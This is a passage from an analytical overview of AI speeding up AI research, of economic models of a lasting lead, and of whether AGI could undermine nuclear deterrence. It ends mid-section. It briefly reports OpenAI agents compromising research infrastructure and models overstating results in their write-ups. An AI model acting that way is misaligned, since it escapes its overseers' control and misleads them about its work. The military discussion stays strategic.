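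If one company automates AI research first, the capability gap between it and its followers will almost certainly widen for a while. Its lead in time will grow only if followers go through the same acceleration more slowly than it did, which is most likely if they have fewer chips and cannot get the leader's models or ideas. A follower with more chips than the leader could overtake it.

### How much faster Anthropic was improving

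The most detailed public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied data on compute, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

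METR's published calculation found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

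Outsiders cannot check the rest of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so Anthropic evidently believes that it can slow its rivals down by keeping what it knows secret.

The scores alone do not show that AI caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He puts AI's share below half after accounting for those chips. If he is right, a company with better AI can extend its lead only as far as it can afford the extra chips, and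 a rival with more money might do just as well.

Even doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes a great deal of AI labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, estimates that software research would have to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because better software is only one source of progress. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if chips and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software research. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times for labour, and raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

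The same reasoning suggests that the fourfold speed in the example would be hard to reach. Software research would have to go 5.5 to 7 times as fast, so labour would have to be 30 to 50 times as productive, even before allowing for harder problems. This is possible if AI soon does the whole job, but another improvement of the size Anthropic has already had would be far from enough.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson thinks its findings rule out the view that a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up research much, but not the view that compute will become the limit later. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Anthropic was still hiring people and adding chips while METR measured its progress,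 so a faster pace does not show that *r* would be above 1 with a fixed number of chips.

A company can also find it hard to tell when its own research has passed an important threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

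### What AI can do without a researcher's help

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

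OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, shows that agents had become better at finishing tasks alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

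The 46% figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably ones they thought agents could handle, so it doesn't measure AI's share of all the research. Even if AI had done 46% of all the work instantly, and people had done the rest at their usual speed, research would have gone less than twice as fast. OpenAI's September report also found that agents did very little high-level planning, and that over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks since the start of the year had needed someone to step in at least once.

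*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do the creative part of AI research. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, though both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew about it.

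This comparison is demanding because the method's inventors succeeded, and many researchers who try to invent one presumably fail. One method is also too small a sample to show what share of research ideas AI could come up with. But OpenAI likewise found that its agents still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

These findings are compatible with METR's. METR studied people working with AI, and a team can work much faster when AI writes its code and monitors its experiments, even if people still come up with most of the important ideas. Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with a new method on its own, and it mostly couldn't. So in 2026 the feedback loop was already working but still depended on people, and the acceleration that Eth and Davidson describe begins only after AI replaces human researchers.

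Some forecasters expect that to happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them helped write. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company will have AI in 2027 that is so good at research that the company would choose it over the world's best human researchers if it could keep only one or the other. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

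### Was anyone pulling away in 2026?

If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, starting level with its rivals, it should have led them by about a year of normal progress by October 2026, or about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But that month, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Anthropic did hold a five-point lead in November, but only for eight days.

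One explanation is that Anthropic's rivals sped up as well. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He added that this was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI's figures are consistent with that, although they measure activity and success on tasks rather than the overall pace of progress.

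Anthropic may also have started from behind, since OpenAI had set most of the records in the previous year. In that case it could have improved faster than its rivals and only just caught up. Or it may have had a larger lead in unreleased models, which METR saw but could not fully describe. Public scores cannot show which explanation is right, because they lag behind each company's internal models.

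If the main competitors have all doubled their pace, no one's lead has grown in months, but each month of lead represents twice as much progress. This affects rivals at the frontier less than it affects anyone whose research has not sped up, such as a developer with few chips and no access to the best models.

A leader can also lose time if it has to pause its work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. If research were moving at four times its normal speed, a pause of that length would lose eight weeks of normal progress. Amodei now wants leading companies to slow down together so that safety work can keep up. Agreement would be harder if any of them believed it was about to gain a large lead.

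## When does an early lead become lasting economic dominance?

An early lead lasts if it widens the gap between leader and follower faster than copying and investment can close it. In the most detailed model of this question, from RAND, a leader rarely becomes overwhelmingly richer unless its technology keeps reinforcing itself for years. The results therefore depend heavily on how likely such long-running reinforcement is.

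### Three gaps between a leader and a follower

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies, which could be countries or alliances, during the transition to AGI. The model tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, is how much more a unit of labour, human or AI, produces in the leader's economy.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour the leader gets by putting AI to work.
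- The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.25 means the leader is about 28% ahead, and 4.6 means the leader has about 100 times as much. If investment in factories and equipment responds quickly, the gap in income per person, Δy, equals Δx + Δz. If it responds slowly, Δy starts at 70% of Δx + Δz and grows as the leader builds more factories and equipment.

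Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the head start, an outside advantage that widens the gap for a limited time. The λ terms describe how an existing gap changes without that advantage. If λ is negative, copying and catch-up investment shrink the gap, and if it is positive, the gap keeps growing.

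The remaining terms link the gaps. AI improves with use, so deployment adds to the technology gap at rate β, though only as far as the hardware can support it. Better technology increases deployment at rate ρ, and higher income pays for more hardware at rate μ. When deployment runs ahead of hardware, the shortage holds it back with strength τ.

### What happens to a head start on its own

The role of λx is easiest to see without the links between the gaps. Suppose the leader's log technology gap grows by 0.5 a year for six months. It reaches 0.25, so the leader's technology is 28% better when the head start ends.

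If λx is −0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.25 × e^(−0.25 × 5), or about 0.07, after five years, and the leader is about 7% ahead. If λx is +0.1, the gap grows to 0.25 × e^(0.1 × 20), or about 1.85, after twenty years, and the leader's technology is about six times as good. The same six-month lead can therefore nearly vanish or grow several-fold depending on λx, which has nothing to do with who was first.

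### How a lead can feed on itself

When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if λx is positive. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson's *r* describes how fast one developer improves, but λx also depends on how well the follower copies.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through a loop between technology and deployment. Better AI leads to more use, and more use yields data and experience that improve the AI. With λx and λz both negative, the gap widens if

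βρ > λxλz

Suppose copying shrinks each gap by 20% a year, so λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, because each gap gains more from the other than it loses to copying.

A hardware shortage weakens this loop, since the leader cannot learn from AI that it has no chips to run. But the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. If technology and hardware leads would otherwise fade, the gap still widens when

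βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, whether the lead grows depends on how scarce hardware is. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead would grow, because βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is only about 0.02. With scarce hardware it shrinks, because βμ is 0.01 and the other side of the condition is 0.015. Doubling μ to 0.1 makes the lead grow even when hardware is scarce, because βμ rises to 0.02 and the other side falls to 0.0075.

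Sytsma's highest value for μ, 0.1, represents spending about 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, as in a wartime mobilisation. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about 0.4% of GDP. So scarce chips tend to slow a leader down, but they can protect a leader that is rich and determined enough to keep buying more than its rival can.

### What the simulations found

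Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered twenty simulated years. The most extreme outcome Sytsma counted was a hundredfold income gap. To open that gap in twenty years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's GDP every year.

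| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Lead fades (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about 20% of runs however long the head start is, because the conditions that determine whether a lead grows don't include the length of the head start. That length affects only how large the gap is when the other forces take over, so a longer head start makes a hundredfold gap within twenty years more likely.

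In the remaining runs, the gap is widening but hasn't reached a hundredfold, and after twenty years the leader is only about 30% richer on average. A country can therefore have what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage for two decades without being much richer than its rival.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two of the 4,000 runs reached that gap through the deployment loop alone. According to Sytsma's plain-language summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took as little as three.

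### How much the assumptions decide

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Technology is self-reinforcing when λx is above zero, which is 62.5% of that range, so it was self-reinforcing by assumption in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. A hundredfold gap emerged in 1,942 of those runs (about 78%), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%).

The overall share therefore mostly reflects how often the model included self-reinforcement. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance, and accepted the model's other assumptions, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time instead of 51%. Sytsma chose the ranges to explore possibilities and does not present the shares as probabilities.

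The upper limit for λx comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. Sytsma assumes that automation makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the benefit stays out of the follower's reach. Under these assumptions, the log gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model uses 0.5 as a compounding rate, so a gap of 2 widens by 1 a year and a gap of 4 by 2. The estimate supports a steadily widening gap better than an accelerating one.

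A constant λx also means that self-reinforcement never stops. With λx at 0.5, a technology lead of 28% grows past a hundredfold in under six years, and by year twenty the ratio has more than 2,000 digits, which is impossible in any real economy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some very large size. If the leader's research slowed first, the follower could also close much of the gap, as in the earlier example of a leader that returned to normal speed after a year.

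The model may also understate the follower's chances. Progress in it is smooth and predictable, so a follower can catch up gradually but can never overtake the leader with a lucky breakthrough.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's research, its supply of chips and its investment in hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year twenty, in runs that would otherwise have reached one:

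| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on reinvestment because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It mostly fails against self-reinforcing technology, partly because Sytsma defined even strong denial as lowering λx by only 0.06, which leaves a leader that starts at 0.3 with 0.24. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might work better.

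Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower starts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strength matters a great deal in them even at a fivefold gap, and strong denial works almost as well when it starts somewhat later. Those results also come from only about 80 runs.

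A follower may not be able to carry out such a policy, because to deny a richer rival chips and equipment, it would need to control something the rival could not make or buy elsewhere.

The model leaves out alliances and any wider political response. Apart from these tests, both sides follow fixed rules for twenty years, whereas a real government whose rival became five times richer would probably change its taxes, spending and alliances. Domestic politics in the leading country could matter as much. Sytsma mentions unemployment and the cost of retraining workers as possible obstacles to deployment, and voters who had lost their jobs might demand limits on AI. The model also assumes that AGI does what its operators want, and it measures income but not whether the leader could use that income to overpower anyone.

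### If people are still needed

In Sytsma's main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. A country can then keep adding AI workers without running short of people, and the AI workers' output grows in proportion to their number as long as the country also adds machines and buildings. Only the strictest definitions of AGI require AI to substitute for human labour this completely.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, collects forecasts of AI's effect on GDP. Nearly all of them assume that AI can replace only part of human labour, and the highest forecast that makes this assumption is a 45% increase after ten years. Even if the leader got that whole benefit and a follower that started equally rich got none, the leader would end up less than one and a half times as rich as the follower.

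For AI that can do everything, the Council cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% a year. In less than 14 years, a country growing at that rate would become a hundred times richer than a follower growing at 3%.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that different tasks complement one another, so work that AI can't do holds back the rest. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. But AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by then, because research needs physical work too. They think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways AI research speeds up automation.

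Sytsma's appendix allows people and AI to be imperfect substitutes. A lead in deployment then matters less while people still do much of the work, but almost as much as it did without this change once AI does most of it. If people and AI complement each other strongly enough, the same formula gives the opposite result. Each addition of AI achieves less, so the deployment loop would weaken as the leader used more AI.

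### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson describes a similar possibility, with a different mechanism, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today, an economy that doubles its output can't quickly double its workforce. With AGI and capable robots, it could use its output to build more workers, which would produce still more. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

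If growth works this way, the larger of two economies increases its relative lead even if both have the same technology. Suppose one starts at 60 and the other at 40, each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its size, and they neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger reaches 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118.

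Countries do trade, though, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AGI could take the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

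Cutting off trade would hurt a country's economy because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to work out for itself how to build the chipmaking machines it now gets from the Dutch company ASML. But if economies doubled every year or faster, even a country that lost two-thirds of its output might recover quickly, and it could threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

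Davidson is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would want to sell it to them, and AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany too. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of American allies is most likely to attempt this, by extending export controls against authoritarian countries.

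A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay ahead even after others matched its technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world. It might have to turn $1 trillion of machines and buildings into more than the $400 trillion that everyone else owns before a rival matched its AI. To do that in nine months, it would have to double its stock every month, but he estimates that just after AGI the stock would double about once a year. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because the company might have AI well beyond AGI by then.

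### Can copying keep up?

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo disputed the objection that other countries could copy the leader's products. He argued that if AI made the leader's economy progress at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take its products apart and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete.

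Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. He argued that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers with equally good AI. But he expected the leader to keep its best AI to itself, and thought that during an intelligence explosion, AI six months behind would be far too slow at copying. Davidson agreed that this was plausible.

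They still disagreed about what would happen once software improvement slowed and the followers' AI caught up. Davidson thought the followers might then have years to copy the leader's factories and robots. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by then. Davidson thought that getting there within about six months might require the leader's stock of machines to double in less than three months, and he doubted that it could. Their dispute is mostly about how fast robots could build more robots, which nobody has yet been able to measure.

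Davidson also pointed out that companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return for their help, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Other governments could tax the factories in their countries. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get round such companies by buying them, hiring their staff or hacking them.

### What history suggests

Past technological leads have usually eroded. According to Sytsma's summary, Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both faded as others copied the technology and further gains became harder. Davidson points out that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Council of Economic Advisers describes the past 25 years as a "great convergence", in which many developing countries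 grew faster than the richest ones.

Over the past two centuries, however, the gap between rich and poor countries has grown much wider. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026).

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the delay between new technologies reaching rich countries and reaching poor ones has become much shorter, but the gap in how intensively those countries use them has grown. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that these two trends account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. This supports Sytsma's decision to treat technology and deployment as separate gaps, because a country can have access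 to the best AI and still fall behind.

A fixed delay can open a wide gap between economies, as it can between AI models. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, AI automates the leading economies over 15 years until they grow at about 18% a year, and poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. At the end of the period studied, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The delay can cause this loss without any feedback from income to technology. So although the fivefold loss is the same size as the gap at which Sytsma's follower begins to act, it doesn't prove that the leader's advantage reinforces itself. Once the follower has automated too, AI adds as much to its growth as to the leader's.

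The ten-year delay reflects obstacles such as expensive capital, unreliable electricity and wages too low to make robots worth buying. These apply much less to China, which Latham-Proença counts among the leading economies because it is already automating its factories quickly. The history of convergence is therefore more encouraging for a second industrial power than for a poor country. Countries that caught up in the past often started by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and poor countries may lose that option if AGI does the work more cheaply.

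## Could the first to have AGI turn it into power over rivals?

The first to have AGI could probably gain quickly from better hacking and intelligence gathering, and more slowly from better conventional weapons. Overpowering a nuclear-armed rival would be much harder, because it would mean disabling nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, in an attack that could not be rehearsed. A lead of a few months would be enough only if AGI sped up building and testing as well as research, or if it produced a decisive weapon made of software alone.

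### From the data centre to the battlefield

Before a new weapon can change a war, somebody has to design it, test it, manufacture it in quantity and train forces to use it. AGI would most directly speed up the design. Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years to design and five more to test, build and bring into service. If AI speeds up only the design work, by a factor of 50, the weapon is ready in a little over five years instead of fifteen.

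Suppose a rival gets equally good AI a year after the leader and follows the same path. The leader then has the weapon to itself for a year. But by then the rival has had years to notice the leader's tests and factories and prepare a defence. To surprise the rival, the leader needs AI that speeds up the later stages too, or a weapon that skips them.

### A disarming cyberattack

Cyberweapons are the fastest route from AGI to power because they need no factory. Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" was a cyberattack that the victim could not answer with one of its own. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down any military without superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a weaker but still serious possibility called "subnuclear dominance", in which a state that could suddenly destroy its rival's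 critical infrastructure would have a sweeping advantage even if the rival's nuclear weapons still worked.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) replies that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even though Russia had strong reasons to try in Ukraine. Weisiger expects AGI to be better at hacking than people are, but sees no reliable way for it to reach systems that are physically disconnected from outside networks.

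Nuclear command systems are probably among the best protected targets for a cyberattack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation, that the American system has more than 150 parts, many of them redundant. An attacker would have to get inside and stay undetected until the day of the attack. It could not test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a copy, which could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

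Cutting off the commanders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the crew what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. The damage could also be temporary, and the attacker would then have to physically destroy the weapons before the victim recovered. A cyberattack on nuclear forces is therefore more plausible as a way to buy time for another attack than as a way to win by itself.

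### Finding every submarine and launcher

Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably remove that ability. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage a rival's nuclear forces from inside its territory.

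AI would be useful for the search. It could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, or pick out missile trucks from more images than human analysts could review. But as Winter-Levy explains, radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic.

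Suppose the attacker has to destroy 112 submarines and launchers, and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all of them is only about one in three. At 99.9% each, it succeeds about 89% of the time, which still leaves roughly a one-in-nine risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also couldn't confirm those percentages. James Fearon makes this point in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues for RAND and Perry World House, arguing that a first strike combines thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can hold a realistic trial.

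The defender also has cheap ways to make the search harder, none of which require AGI. It can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or play recordings of submarines underwater. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move them to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where a rival's submarine hunters could not follow.

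New submarines take much longer. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. Before the last of the twelve submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that there may be no credible way to modify existing systems to fix the weaknesses that AI finds.

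Whether deterrence holds therefore depends on whether the attacker's AI improves faster than the defender adapts. Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice anyone who fills the oceans with sensors, and to respond. They might not notice if a country's AI suddenly got better at interpreting data the country already collects. That could open a temporary "window of vulnerability", especially in a fast intelligence explosion. A partial precedent is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, which was at times good, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

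### Could cheap interceptors complete the job?

An attacker would not need a perfect first strike if it could shoot down the missiles that survived. Currently, the side firing missiles has the advantage over the side trying to stop them. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

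*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could reverse this advantage by making military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. If the follower built more missiles, the leader could defeat each one for less than the missile cost to build.

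In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and makes it much cheaper than the missile. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. This could be enough for a rich country that had only a few surviving missiles to stop, but cheap decoys could easily give the attacker the advantage again.

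Even the tenfold fall in costs looks difficult unless production becomes much cheaper. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research accounts for 28–48% of spending and overheads for 21–22%. If AI made both free, costs would fall by about 50–70%, but a tenfold fall requires 90%. Pimpale expects further savings because production budgets also pay for engineers, and because design and testing make up most of the price of many components. For example, a $100,000 instrument that satellites use to orient themselves may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

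A follower could also stop relying on missiles that fly through space. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that if smugglers can bring in huge quantities of drugs, a state might hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's cities.

Pimpale's argument is the most concrete case that AI could undermine deterrence, and it doesn't depend on unknown physics or better robots. But the programme it describes would take many years and involve launches that everyone could watch. It is a stronger argument that a long lead in AI and industry could be decisive than that a lead of a few months could be.

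### What a nuclear-armed rival can refuse

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength largely determine the winner. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it give up its nuclear weapons. So even a hundredfold economic lead would not necessarily let one nuclear power dictate to another.

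Some strategists think an imperfect first strike could still bring political power. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of China's nuclear weapons, the traditional view is that little would have changed, because the surviving 10% could do unacceptable damage. In the "damage limitation" view, which has long influenced American policy, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so an American threat to escalate would become more believable. Better AI cannot settle which view is right, because that depends on how much damage a leader would accept.

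Many disputes are also not worth risking nuclear war. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help the first user of AGI seize disputed territory, and that China might use it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An article in Lawfare (2025) nevertheless argues that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race.

### Drones by the billion

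Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, until the leader has "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". A country without such factories could not match that output.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the factories can multiply. Going from a million drones a year to a billion requires about ten doublings. That would take ten years if capacity doubled every year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, or two and a half years if it doubled every three months. Converting car and electronics plants would give the country a head start, but it would still need enough motors, batteries and explosives.

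A drone advantage can fade within a war. Weisiger points out that in Ukraine both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. Modern armies also destroy each other's equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply would limit what an army run by AGI could achieve. Drones may help defenders more than attackers, since attackers have to cross open ground. An AGI-equipped army could still crush an unprepared one, but it would gain less against an advanced army that already used ordinary AI.

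### Planning and command

Even without new weapons, an AI could use existing forces more effectively if it planned better than any general. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it might set traps that a shallower planner could not see. It could also react faster than people.

Good planning doesn't remove chance, though. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because the French and British were slow to recognise the main attack. Had they moved their troops sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. AGI could perhaps find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. An opponent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If a general picks the direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AGI, however intelligent, can work out the choice before the order goes out.

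Militaries would also have to let the AI command. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore. A government in a hurry could overrule its officers, but that would be risky. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated warfare would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that governments might let AI decide even whether to launch nuclear weapons.

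### Persuasion

Persuasion could in principle defeat every defence described so far, because people operate the disconnected networks and guard the missiles. Fearon admits having no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But Fearon considers mass mind control fanciful and expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and less trusting, which could weaken a rival without making it obey.

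Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected an argument came from an enemy's AGI might resist more fiercely. Persuasion is easier to test on a small scale than a nuclear first strike, so the AGI leader could improve its methods quickly. But it would also need access to the right people, and changed opinions may take years to change a government's policy. Blackmailing one official could be much faster, but that is a familiar kind of intelligence operation.

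### How a few months could equal the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War assumes that AI can compress 20 to 30 years of military progress into the length of the leader's lead. The shorter the lead, the faster progress has to be:

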